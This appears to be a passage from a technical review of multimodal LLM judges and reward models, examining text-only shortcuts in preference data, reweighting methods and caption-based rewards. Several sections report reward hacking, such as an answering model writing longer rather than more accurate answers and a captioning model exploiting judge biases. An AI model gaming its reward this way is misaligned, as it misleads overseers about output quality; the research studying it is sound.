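Park and colleagues used the edited answers to train a judge, which they call Perception-Judge. It receives the image, the question and all three answers in shuffled order, and scores each answer. The target ranking puts the correct answer first, the one with only a false detail second, and the doubly damaged one last. The researchers describe the reward as based on an edit distance, but its values follow a simpler rule:

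reward = 1 − (pairs of answers in the wrong order) / 3

The correct ranking gets a reward of 1, a ranking with one pair reversed gets 2/3, and a fully reversed ranking or output in an invalid format gets 0. The judge produces five verdicts for each item. The training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), makes verdicts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

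A judge can earn much of this reward without the image. If it always puts the doubly damaged answer last and guesses the order of the other two, it gets 1 half the time and 2/3 otherwise, an average of 0.83. A random ranking would average 0.5, so text alone can provide two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. The judge needs the image for the remaining third, unless the edits leave clues in the wording.

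Training Flex-Judge-VL-7B this way raised its accuracy on pairs where the only error was a false visual detail from 76.6% to 85.7%. Wrong verdicts with a correct direct answer, which the researchers most wanted to reduce, fell from 14.1% to 7.6% of all pairs, and those with an incorrect direct answer fell from 9.4% to 6.7%. On the Nobel Prize question, the trained judge pointed out both wrong numbers and gave the correct difference.

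The trained judge still repeats some claims that it should check. When asked at what angle a man is holding a plate, CogVLM answered 90 degrees and justified this with the plate's horizontal and vertical lines. People gave the answer 1 out of 5, but the judge repeated the explanation and called it accurate. The researchers attribute such failures to current models' limited perception, particularly of three-dimensional scenes. The judge's written explanation is consistent with limited perception, but also with following the answer's text.

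### Results on answers nobody had edited

The researchers also tested the trained judges on the original answers in MLLM-as-a-Judge, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. For this comparison, they trained a second judge from Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. For scores, the table gives both the published average and a simple mean of the 14 datasets, calculated from the published results. Lower ranking distances are better.

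| Judge | Score correlation: published average | Score correlation: mean of 14 datasets | Pairs without ties | Ranking distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 0.404 | 0.303 | 62.3% | 0.517 |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 0.466 | 0.350 | 64.5% | 0.505 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 0.419 | 0.356 | 66.3% | 0.498 |
| Perception-Judge-Qwen3-4B | 0.457 | 0.381 | 69.1% | 0.444 |
| GPT-4V | 0.424 | 0.424 | 71.7% | 0.361 |
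| GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.439 | 73.6% | not given |

Both trained judges improved on all three tasks, though by less than on the edited answers. Their accuracy on pairs rose by 2.2 and 2.8 percentage points. Larger models also improved with training. At 32 billion parameters, the Flex-Judge version went from 69.4% to 70.9% on pairs.

The comparison with closed models is less favorable than Park and colleagues suggest. They write that their judge matches GPT-4o at scoring, but the two models' published averages don't seem to be calculated the same way. GPT-4o's average is the mean of its 14 results, while the trained judges' averages are much higher than the means of their results. Perhaps the researchers pooled all the answers before calculating the correlation. With simple means for every model, both trained judges trail GPT-4o and GPT-4V. Park and colleagues also claim an advantage over most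 closed models at ranking answers, but both trained judges are less accurate at this task than GPT-4V and the old Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision (0.432).

A companion abstract, *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge for Mathematical and Scientific Reasoning*, reports that gains were largest on mathematical and scientific tasks. The main paper's scoring results don't show this. For the judge based on Flex-Judge-VL-7B, the correlation rose by 0.019 on MathVista and 0.038 on ScienceQA, but by 0.092 on COCO photographs and 0.105 on questions about image aesthetics.

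It is also unclear how much the edited answers contributed. In a separate experiment with 10,000 training items per version, the researchers compared them with ordinary preference pairs from MMPR:

| Training of Flex-Judge-VL-7B | Score correlation: published average | Score correlation: mean of 14 datasets | Pairs without ties | Ranking distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.404 | 0.303 | 62.3% | 0.517 |
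| Ordinary pairs | 0.454 | 0.332 | 64.1% | 0.515 |
| Edited answers, in pairs | 0.458 | 0.328 | 64.4% | 0.513 |
| Edited answers, ranked in threes | 0.476 | 0.359 | 64.8% | 0.500 |

Ordinary pairs produced most of the improvement in the published score average and in accuracy on pairs. Replacing them with pairs of edited answers made almost no difference, though score correlation fell slightly by the simple mean. Ranking three answers at once helped more. The researchers didn't try this with three ordinary answers, so the benefit may come from the ranking task rather than the false visual details.

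Edited answers may still be better at teaching a judge to notice visual errors. Zou and colleagues found that removing the images barely lowers accuracy on this benchmark's pairs, so it is a poor measure of that skill. The more relevant comparison would show how well the judge trained on ordinary pairs grades answers with one false visual detail, but Park and colleagues don't report that result.

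### The missing test without images

The researchers also report no text-only control, in which judges would compare the correct and edited answers without the image. This is a serious gap because the experiment relies on the text not revealing which answer is correct. If judges scored well above 50% without the image, part of the 69.5% and 76.6% measured with it would not depend on vision.

The wording could reveal which answer is correct. The edited answers come from a different model than many of the originals, and synthetic rejected answers can contain telltale wording. A false detail may also be less plausible than the true one. If the edit turns a yellow banana blue, a judge can reject the edited answer using its language prior.

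A judge can even answer some questions without the image. One in *PPJD 10k*, a larger version of the training set, gives the lengths of two sides of a right triangle, 21 and 11, and asks for its area. If the right angle lies between these sides, the area is half their product, 115.5, which is the listed answer. Each edited version must end with a different result, so a judge can reject both by calculating the area.

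Flex-Judge-VL-7B learned to judge from text examples alone, yet it made fewer errors of both kinds than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Learning to reason in text may have helped it use the image, or it may have become better at noticing clues in the answers. The accuracy figures can't show which of these happened.

The same doubt applies more strongly to the trained judge, because its training answers and the test answers contain the same kind of edits. The researchers removed training items that overlap with the benchmark, but the judge could still learn how edited answers tend to read. Its gains on unedited answers suggest that it learned something more general, though not necessarily to use the image.

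Park and colleagues have released the trained judges and the 3,000-item training set, *PPJD 3k*, so others could run a version of the missing control. They would have Flex-Judge-VL-7B and the judge trained from it rank new answers edited in the same way, with and without the images. If training raised accuracy equally in both conditions, the judge would have learned to recognize the edits from their wording. If accuracy rose only with the images, that would be good evidence that the judge had learned to check answers against them.

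## Reward models that learn to score from the text

Park and colleagues trained a judge on edited answers without checking whether the wording alone reveals the edits. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar check on reward models by training the same model with and without images on three public datasets of preference pairs. On new pairs from the same dataset, the images made almost no difference to accuracy. On pairs from the other datasets, even the models trained with images did much worse.

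### How a reward model learns from preference pairs

A reward model returns a number instead of a written verdict. Li and colleagues built theirs from InternVL2-8B, an open VLM. They replaced the part that predicts the next word with a single linear layer that turns the model's last internal state into a score. The model receives an image, a question and one answer at a time, so it scores the two answers in a pair separately.

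Training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn two scores into the probability that one option beats the other. With r for the score, the formulas are:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r chosen − r rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

loss = −log σ(r chosen − r rejected)

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the model gives the correct preference a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss.

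The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Both answers come with the same image, so anything the image alone adds to the scores cancels out. The model can use the image to reduce the loss only by comparing it with what each answer claims. It can also reduce the loss by learning patterns in the wording that predict the chosen answer, which is often easier.

### VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V

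The three datasets contain similar questions but differ in how their pairs were produced. Other researchers have used the same datasets to train answering models with direct preference optimization.

*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) collected answers to about 82,000 questions and instructions from a pool of 12 VLMs, with at least four models answering each one. GPT-4V received the image and rated every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. In any pair of answers, the one with the higher average rating counts as the chosen one.

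Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced POVID in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. They took about 17,000 questions from LLaVA's training data and used the existing answers as the chosen ones. To make the rejected answers, they had GPT-4V insert hallucinations into the chosen ones. One image shows two men in a small boat with a television on board. The chosen answer describes this correctly, while the rejected one adds fishing poles and a claim that one of the men is fishing.

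For *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators correct a VLM's answers by rewriting only the hallucinated parts, on average 2.65 passages in a 64-word answer. Each correction gives a preference pair, with the corrected answer as the chosen one and the original as the rejected one. The first version of the dataset had 1,400 prompts, and Li, Wen and colleagues used a larger version.

| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Training questions | Chosen answer is longer |
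|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | Rated higher by GPT-4V | Rated lower by GPT-4V | 79,258 | 59.8% |
| POVID | Existing answer | Same answer with inserted hallucinations | 16,336 | 31.5% |
| RLHF-V | Answer after human correction | Same answer before correction | 5,265 | 67.8% |

### Accuracy with and without the images

Li and colleagues set aside 1,000 questions from VLFeedback and 400 from each of the other datasets for testing, with no images in common between training and test. They then removed the images in training, testing or both. The table shows how often the model scored the chosen answer higher.

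| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Without images | With images | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| With images | Without images | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

A model that never received an image came within 1.7 percentage points of the standard model on every dataset. On RLHF-V, the 1.5-point gap is smaller than the standard error of either result, so it could be due to chance.

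The last row is an ordinary image ablation, so its result could mean either that the model ignores the image or that the text alone is enough to judge most pairs. Training a second model without images shows that the text is enough for most of these pairs, at least for a model that has learned the patterns of that dataset. It doesn't show whether the standard model relies on those patterns, which the tests on other datasets examine.

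### Where the shortcuts come from

The text-only models must have learned other patterns besides answer length. Always choosing the shorter answer in POVID would be right for at most 68.5% of pairs, and always choosing the longer one in RLHF-V for 67.8%, far below the text-only models' accuracy. Li and colleagues also removed pairs from each test set until the chosen answer was as often shorter as longer, and the models' accuracy fell only slightly.

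In POVID, the likely clue is that GPT-4V often added description the question hadn't asked for, besides changing facts. For example, when one question asks whether a person is standing next to water, the rejected answer moves the person onto an ice field and also mentions buildings in the distance. Li and colleagues found that the models had learned to associate such irrelevant description with bad answers. When they slightly changed the wording of both answers to one question, neither the standard model nor the text-only one gave the correct answer the higher score. This is a single example, but it is consistent with the near-perfect accuracy without images.

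A language prior doesn't explain POVID's result well, because Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4V for plausible hallucinations, such as objects that often occur together, like fishing poles and a small boat. A model that preferred the more probable description would therefore tend to choose the wrong answer. GPT-4 wrote the original answers and GPT-4V wrote the edited versions, so small differences in phrasing may also be enough to tell them apart.

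The result for RLHF-V is more surprising, because its creators had tried to prevent shortcuts. Yu and colleagues describe the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer as a sum of three parts:

Y = Yp + Ys + Yn

Yp is the behavior people prefer, such as accuracy. Ys is a shallow pattern that happens to go with the preferred answers, such as more frequent use of certain words, and Yn is random variation in phrasing. They argue that correcting only the hallucinated passages removes Ys and Yn. But an accuracy of 85.5% without images shows that the corrections still followed a predictable pattern, at least in the larger version. Perhaps the VLM kept making the same kinds of mistakes, and the text-only model learned to recognize them.

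In VLFeedback, the style of an answer could hint at how highly it was rated. GPT-4V's own answers received an average rating of 4.70, while the averages of the other 11 models ranged from 2.35 to 3.95. A reward model that recognized GPT-4V's style could therefore correctly judge many of the pairs that include a GPT-4V answer. But if all 12 models were equally likely to appear, GPT-4V would be in only one pair in six, so the differences between the other models must matter too.

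GPT-4V's ratings may themselves depend on the text. Li, Xie and colleagues noticed that its ratings for helpfulness and for faithfulness to the image had similar distributions, and they suspect that it rated answers as more faithful when they seemed helpful. In a sample of 200 pairs, people agreed with GPT-4V 76% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. The text-only reward model matched GPT-4V's preferences in 85.4% of its test pairs. The two samples may differ in difficulty, but the comparison suggests that the reward model learned GPT-4V's scoring tendencies as well as what makes an answer good.

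### Testing on a different dataset

If a reward model had learned to check answers against images, it should also work on pairs that someone else made. Li and colleagues tested each model trained with images on all three datasets:

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

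Average accuracy was 91.4% on the dataset used for training and 68.1% on the others. The worst result was 47.8% on RLHF-V, from a model that made no mistakes on POVID, even though both datasets contrast an accurate answer with a hallucinated version of it. Li and colleagues call this result worse than random, but with 400 pairs it can't be distinguished from 50%.

Length may contribute to this failure, since the better answer is usually the shorter one in POVID and the longer one in RLHF-V. But length can't fully explain how the models transfer, because the model trained on VLFeedback, where the better answer is more often longer, still reached 89.5% on POVID.

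The amount of data doesn't explain the differences either. The model trained on only 3,000 of VLFeedback's questions averaged 78.8% accuracy on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for the model trained on the full set. The model trained on POVID's 16,336 pairs averaged 53.9%. The comparison with RLHF-V is less even, because each VLFeedback question has four answers, which can provide up to six pairs, while each RLHF-V question provides one.

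To test whether the standard models relied on text-only shortcuts, the researchers split the pairs in each combination of training and test data by whether the text-only model judged them correctly. In all six combinations, the standard model was less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. The gap ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

Suppose, for illustration, that the text-only model is right on 60% of the pairs. A standard model with an overall accuracy of 68.1% and a gap of 39.5 points would then be right on 83.9% of those pairs and 44.4% of the rest. When the learned wording pattern pointed to the wrong answer, the model would follow the pattern more often than the image.

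Part of the gap could come from pairs with unclear or wrong labels, which any two models will tend to fail on together. Splitting the pairs by the mistakes of a second model trained with images would show how much of the gap these labels explain. Li and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so the 39.5 points are probably an overestimate of how much the models depend on shortcuts.

They tested whether more visual detail would help. InternVL2 splits a large image into smaller pieces before processing it, and raising the maximum number of pieces preserves more detail. This improved overall accuracy on other datasets for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V. But raising the maximum from 6 to 12 barely reduced the gap between the two groups of pairs, so weak perception seems to be only part of the problem. Using a larger model didn't solve it either, as versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion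 parameters all did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V.

### Giving more weight to pairs that the text doesn't settle

Li and colleagues argue that removing every shortcut from a dataset is impractical, because even people may not notice them all. They changed the training instead. A second reward model, identical at the start, trains alongside the main one but never receives the images. Pairs that this text-only twin finds hard count more in the training of the main model:

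weight = L text / (L image + L text)

L text is the twin's Bradley-Terry loss on the pair, and L image is the main model's. The main model's loss on each pair is then multiplied by the weight. The invented pairs below show the effect when the main model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher in both cases:

| | Easy for the twin | Hard for the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Twin's score difference (chosen − rejected) | +3 | −1 |
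| L text | 0.049 | 1.313 |
| L image | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Weight | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Weighted loss | 0.042 | 0.253 |

Both pairs would affect training equally without the weights, which make the pair that the text doesn't settle count six times as much. Each training step treats the weight as a fixed number, so the main model can't reduce its loss by changing the weight.

Pairs that the text does settle still count. If both models have the same loss, the weight is 0.5. The researchers also derive an approximate weight for models that fit the data well:

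weight ≈ 1 / (2 − ρ)

Some uncertainty remains after reading the text, and ρ is the share of it that the image removes. The weight is 0.5 if the image removes none of this uncertainty and rises to 1 if it removes all of it.

Training this way raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%. On the dataset used for training, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2%, as expected if the model stops using patterns that work only there. The gap between pairs the twin got right and pairs it got wrong also narrowed in all six combinations. The smaller models improved on other datasets too, by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 at 4 billion.

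These results suggest that the main model relied less on shortcuts in its training data, but they don't necessarily mean that it used the images more. It could instead have learned wording patterns that hold across several datasets. Li and colleagues don't report testing the reweighted models without images, which would help to settle this. A model that checks answers against the image should lose more accuracy in that test than it did before reweighting.

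The method may also put too much weight on mislabeled pairs. The twin has a high loss on such a pair because the label is wrong. Once the main model begins to memorize the wrong label, its own loss falls and the weight moves toward 1. Such pairs could be common, since GPT-4V and people disagreed 24% of the time on VLFeedback, though people disagreed with each other just as often.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

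Reward models are used to pick or reinforce good answers, so accuracy on pairs measures their value only indirectly. Li and colleagues had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question in MM-Vet, LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) and MMHal-V, which tests for hallucinations. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and GPT-4o graded the selected answers. Higher scores are better on all three benchmarks.

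| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

In two cases, choosing answers with a standard reward model gave clearly worse results than no selection. The model trained on POVID lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 3.7 points, and the one trained on RLHF-V lowered the MM-Vet score by 3.5. A reward model can therefore judge 87% or even 100% of the pairs from its own dataset correctly and still choose badly among new answers.

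Reweighting improved all nine results, and every reweighted model did at least as well as no selection. This consistency is better evidence than any single difference, because LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions and the paper doesn't report margins of error.

GPT-4o may share the fault that the experiment is meant to measure. Zou and colleagues found that it strongly prefers fuller answers, even when they are wrong. LLaVA-Bench was designed for grading from a written description. MMHal-V, Li and colleagues' version of MMHal-Bench, adds the images to the grading, but GPT-4o may not use them.

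This bias could have affected the comparisons differently. A standard model trained on POVID may favor short answers, because the better answer in that dataset is usually shorter. If reweighting weakened that preference, the selected answers would become fuller, and GPT-4o might score them higher for that alone. With RLHF-V, reweighting should have the opposite effect, because the standard model may favor longer answers. The RLHF-V gains of 4.6 points on MM-Vet and 6.5 on LLaVA-Bench are therefore harder to attribute to GPT-4o's bias. Human grades for a sample of the selected answers would be a better test.

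### Reward models from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison by Li, Wen and colleagues, which removed images in both training and testing, on a reward model from 2026. Indirect evidence suggests that reward models still learn to score from the text.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, identify the same weakness in newer data. In MM-RLHF, for example, people ranked answers from a fixed set of models, so the chosen answers often come from the stronger models and a reward model can learn to recognize their style. For their own dataset, Zhang and colleagues had a single model write all the candidate answers to a question. GPT-5.2 then scored them against a known correct answer.

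This removes most but not all differences in authorship. When every candidate was poor, a different model that had access to the correct answer wrote a better one, which reintroduces a difference in style. When all were good, the original model wrote a worse one from a noisy copy of the image, which keeps the style the same.

A reward model trained on 317,000 pairs from the new data scored 78.9% overall across three benchmarks, compared with 72.7% for one trained on the same number of pairs from VLFeedback. The improvement could come from fewer shortcuts. It could also come from more accurate labels, since GPT-5.2 had access to the correct answer and VLFeedback's GPT-4V did not. Training a text-only model on each dataset would help to separate these explanations.

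Zhang and colleagues also found that adding five existing datasets, including VLFeedback and POVID, lowered overall accuracy from 79.4% to 75.5%. After they cleaned the added data, accuracy rose to 80.5%. Their cleaning mainly corrects or discards doubtful labels, which is unlikely to remove POVID's shortcut because its labels are mostly right but the wording reveals them.

*BaseReward* (2025) reports that training on preference pairs without images improves a reward model for image questions. This is reasonable to the extent that clear writing and sound reasoning matter in both settings, but it also means a reward model can improve on image benchmarks without getting better at checking images. The result needs independent confirmation because the *BaseReward* model isn't public, and Zhang and colleagues found that its published scores for parts of a benchmark don't match its overall score.

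*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence of shortcuts. They keep a VLM from the Qwen3-VL family unchanged and train only a small linear layer on its internal states. In one test, the layer learned to prefer captions written by people to a model's captions of the same images, apparently by judging who wrote each caption rather than whether it was true. It then chose correctly in only 36% of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, and in a separate test it selected the captions with more hallucinations.

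To avoid this, they change a fact within a single caption, such as by turning a red fence blue, which keeps the author, length and style the same. About two-thirds of their pairs are made this way. Most of the others use reordered or spliced captions, which are usually shorter than the originals.

Even this small difference in length seems to have had a large effect. On the safety and bias part of Multimodal RewardBench, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 99.8% and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 18.7%, although both used the same method. Li, Fan and colleagues attribute the gap to length. In a related set of runs, the smaller version tended to give longer answers lower scores (a correlation of −0.57), while the larger one tended to give them higher scores (+0.44). A near-perfect benchmark result can therefore come from a bias toward short answers that happens to suit the benchmark.

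Single-fact edits may also leave clues in the text. The reward model recognized 82.0% of captions with one edit, 97.3% with three and 99.6% when the researchers changed every color, number, size and spatial word they could. Accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench hardly changed (67.3%, 67.3% and 68.1%). More edits give the model more errors to find by checking the image, but they also make the text stranger. The main experiments include no run without images, so they can't show how much each effect contributed to the higher recognition rates.

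As in the best-of-64 experiment, a reward model's accuracy on pairs poorly predicted how well it selected answers. When choosing among 16 captions, the models trained on edited captions picked ones no better than the captioning model's default output. The researchers then trained a new version on the captioning model's own successes and failures, using an automatic check for objects that aren't in the image. Its selections lowered the rate of such hallucinations by 5.1 percentage points, but it scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of two models trained on edited captions. The same check supplied the training labels and measured the improvement, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of visual error.

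## Training rewards computed from captions

A reward model that interprets images poorly may still detect a false claim if it also has a written description of the image. Since 2023, researchers have used captions to compute rewards for this reason, either alongside the image or in place of it. More recent work trains models to write captions and bases the reward on each caption's quality. In all these designs, details missing from the caption can go unchecked.

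### Captions beside the image

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first VLM trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers and were told to choose the one with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither had any. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then trained the answering model to get high scores from it.

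The reward model started from the same kind of VLM as the answering model and had similar weaknesses. In early experiments, it sometimes missed hallucinations in the new answers. This led to reward hacking, in which a model earns higher rewards without giving better answers. The answering model learned to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones.

Sun and colleagues kept the image in the reward model's input and added what they call factual information. For questions about COCO photographs, this was the five captions that come with each photograph. For questions from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice dataset, it was three written explanations of the correct answer. Two penalties also lowered the reward, one for choosing the wrong option when the correct one was known and one for length.

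MMHal-Bench measures hallucinations with 96 open-ended questions that had made an earlier LLaVA model hallucinate. Text-only GPT-4 grades each response using the names of the object categories in the image and a correct answer written by a person. Its judgments of whether answers from two models contained hallucinations matched human judgments 94% of the time.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. LLaVA-Bench is the benchmark that Liu and colleagues grade from written descriptions.

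| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF with captions, known answers and penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 7.1 points without reducing hallucinations, which fits the researchers' account of reward hacking. The added information improved the hallucination score by 0.3, a small gain on 96 questions, reported without a margin of error. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the captions, because Sun and colleagues didn't test them without the penalties. They warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, so a length penalty alone might raise the score.

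The trained model still added details that its grader could not check. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered "the Houston airport" when asked where a photograph was taken. After training, it answered that the photograph showed the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and claimed that a sign gave the airport's name. The human reference answer mentions only a slogan, "Welcome to Houston, Texas", which does not identify the airport because Houston has two large ones. Sun and colleagues present the trained model's answer as an example of a more helpful one.

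### A caption in place of the video

Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, removed the visual input from the grader altogether. Their model, LLaVA-Hound, answers questions about videos, and showing every video to GPT-4V would have been slow and expensive. They used captions instead:

1. GPT-4V received ten evenly spaced frames from each of 900,000 videos and wrote a detailed caption.
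2. ChatGPT wrote questions and correct answers from a sample of the captions.
3. LLaVA-Hound watched the videos and wrote six answers to each of 20,000 questions.
4. ChatGPT received the question, the correct answer, the caption and one of LLaVA-Hound's answers. It explained its assessment and gave a score from 1 to 5.
5. For each question, the researchers paired an answer that scored at least 3 with one that scored lower. This produced about 17,000 preference pairs, which they used to train the model directly.

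The scoring cost less than $20, compared with $3,000 for the human comparisons behind LLaVA-RLHF.

To check ChatGPT's scores, the researchers had GPT-4V grade answers from the video frames. Scores from both judges were available for two answers about each of 490 videos. The scores had a correlation of 0.47, and both judges gave the same answer the higher score in just over 70% of the pairs without ties. GPT-4V's scores averaged 3.5, compared with 2.9 for ChatGPT.

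The agreement is moderate, and the sample was fairly easy because the researchers had selected one answer that ChatGPT rated well and one that it rated poorly for each video. The two judges are also not independent, because GPT-4V wrote the captions and could repeat its misreadings when judging.

The check also provides little evidence about details that the captions omit, because ChatGPT wrote the questions from the captions and rarely asked about such details. An answer can still include one, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how the two judges scored those answers. They also didn't test ChatGPT with only the question and the correct answer, which would have shown how much the caption contributed.

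Training on these pairs raised the model's average accuracy on three existing video benchmarks from 62.7% to 70.8%. The correct answers in these benchmarks don't come from GPT-4V's captions, so this gain is better evidence than the similar gains on a new test that the researchers built from captions. The trained model's score ranged from 70.8% to 82.0% depending on which of three ChatGPT versions graded the answers, but it beat the untrained model by at least 7 points with each version.

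Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. Newer VLMs can grade images and video frames directly, so researchers no longer have to use a text-only grader. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts later training methods into three groups: those that reward success at a task with a checkable result, such as answering a question; those that learn from preferences or imitate reference answers; and those that score individual facts.

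### Captions that must answer questions

Text-only graders are still useful when the caption itself is what the model is learning to write. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, train a VLM to write captions and then have a language model answer multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone:

reward = questions answered correctly / questions asked

If a question asks for the color of a frisbee, the language model can answer it when the caption mentions a red frisbee but has to guess when the caption omits the color. Because the model grades without seeing the image, the questions test whether the caption is complete.

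This works only if the questions can't be answered without the caption. Xing and colleagues had a large VLM write the questions and a smaller one, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, try each with and without the image. They kept only the questions the smaller model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it.

When scores from two VLM judges replaced this reward for comparison, the captioning model learned to exploit each judge's biases. UnifiedReward, which had been trained on many short captions, gave short captions higher scores, and the captions shrank until the model wrote only ":description". Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave long captions higher scores, so the model learned to add passages unrelated to the image.

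The researchers then measured what share of benchmark questions a language model could answer from each model's captions. The average was 39.9% before training, 38.4% after training with UnifiedReward, 42.5% with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge and 48.3% with CapRL. This test closely resembles CapRL's own reward, which gives CapRL an advantage. Using the captions to train other VLMs provides more independent evidence. With the same images, training on CapRL's captions gave an average score of 59.9 across 12 benchmarks, compared with 57.1 for captions from an existing dataset.

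But the reward depends only on what the questions cover, so it doesn't penalize invented details elsewhere in the caption. In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this side effect by splitting captions into short claims and having a VLM check each one against the image. The correctness score averaged 67.77 for CapRL's starting model and 66.91 for CapRL. It fell on seven of the nine datasets and rose on the other two.

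A drop of 0.86 points without a margin of error is weak evidence for what Tang and colleagues call a significant increase in hallucinations. Their training curves are more suggestive, since correctness fell markedly late in training while the reward kept rising.

They propose rewarding both completeness and correctness. For correctness, a VLM checks the caption's claims against the image during training too. In their results on OCRBench images, neither reward is enough alone. Rewarding only correctness raised the correctness score from 82.32 to 83.55, but the share of questions that the captions could answer fell from 50.16% to 40.45%. A model can avoid false claims by saying less. With both rewards, the correctness score was 83.09 and the captions could answer 55.34% of the questions.

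### Removing the image or the reference caption

*VCap* combines text and image in a different way. The reward model receives the image, the caption to be graded and a reference caption of the same image. It lists facts from the reference that the new caption omits and points on which the two disagree, and it uses the image to decide which of these are real errors. It then scores correctness, completeness and text quality from 0 to 10:

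reward = 0.05 × correctness + 0.04 × completeness + 0.01 × text quality

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B this way on about 29,000 images, using reference captions that the same model had generated before training. They then repeated the training with either the reference or the image removed from the reward model's input. The captioning model always received the image. CapMAS and DecapBench are caption benchmarks, and CapMAS averages three scores, including factuality.

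| Input to the reward model | CapMAS | CapMAS factuality | DecapBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.91 | 76.25 | 69.17 |
| Image and reference | 81.52 | 81.48 | 73.32 |
| Reference only | 81.04 | 81.37 | 71.66 |
| Image only | 77.65 | 76.27 | 69.52 |

Removing the reference lowered the CapMAS score by 3.87 points, while removing the image lowered it by only 0.48. Without the image, the model kept 87% of its training gain on CapMAS and 60% on DecapBench. It gained almost nothing on either without the reference.

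The reward model was therefore much better at comparing two captions than at grading one from the image alone. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports a related problem with giving each caption one overall score as the reward. The reward rose quickly while the captions became much shorter, especially without a reference. Captions stayed longer when the reward was based on comparing individual claims.

The reference captions already contain visual information, because a VLM generated them from the images, so the asymmetry doesn't mean that visual information is unimportant. The reward model still has a description when the image is removed, much as in a caption-then-judge pipeline, but it becomes an ordinary VLM judge without the reference.

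Text dominance and weak perception could each explain why the image-only judge did so badly, and the results don't distinguish between them. The researchers could test whether the full reward model uses the image by putting a false detail into the reference and checking whether captions that repeat it get higher rewards.

Training with a reward model that did not see the image improved factuality by about 5 points, even though the references came from the untrained model and must contain many of its mistakes. This may be because true claims recur when a model describes the same image several times, while many hallucinations appear only once. Captions that agree with the reference would then tend to be more accurate. Rewarding that agreement would not correct a mistake that the model makes every time, because the reference would contain it too.

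Lu and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why an incomplete reference can be enough. Suppose an image contains N facts and the reference covers m of them. If a caption's e errors each concern a different fact, chosen at random, the probability that none concerns a fact in the reference is:

P(no error caught) = (N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − m − e + 1)/(N − e + 1)

If there are 10 facts and the reference covers 3 of them, a single error has a 70% chance of going undetected, and two errors have a 47% chance of both going undetected. If the reference covers 6, these probabilities fall to 40% and 13%. In either case, a caption with fewer errors has a higher expected reward. The researchers conclude that a weak reference only weakens the training signal and doesn't change which caption is best.

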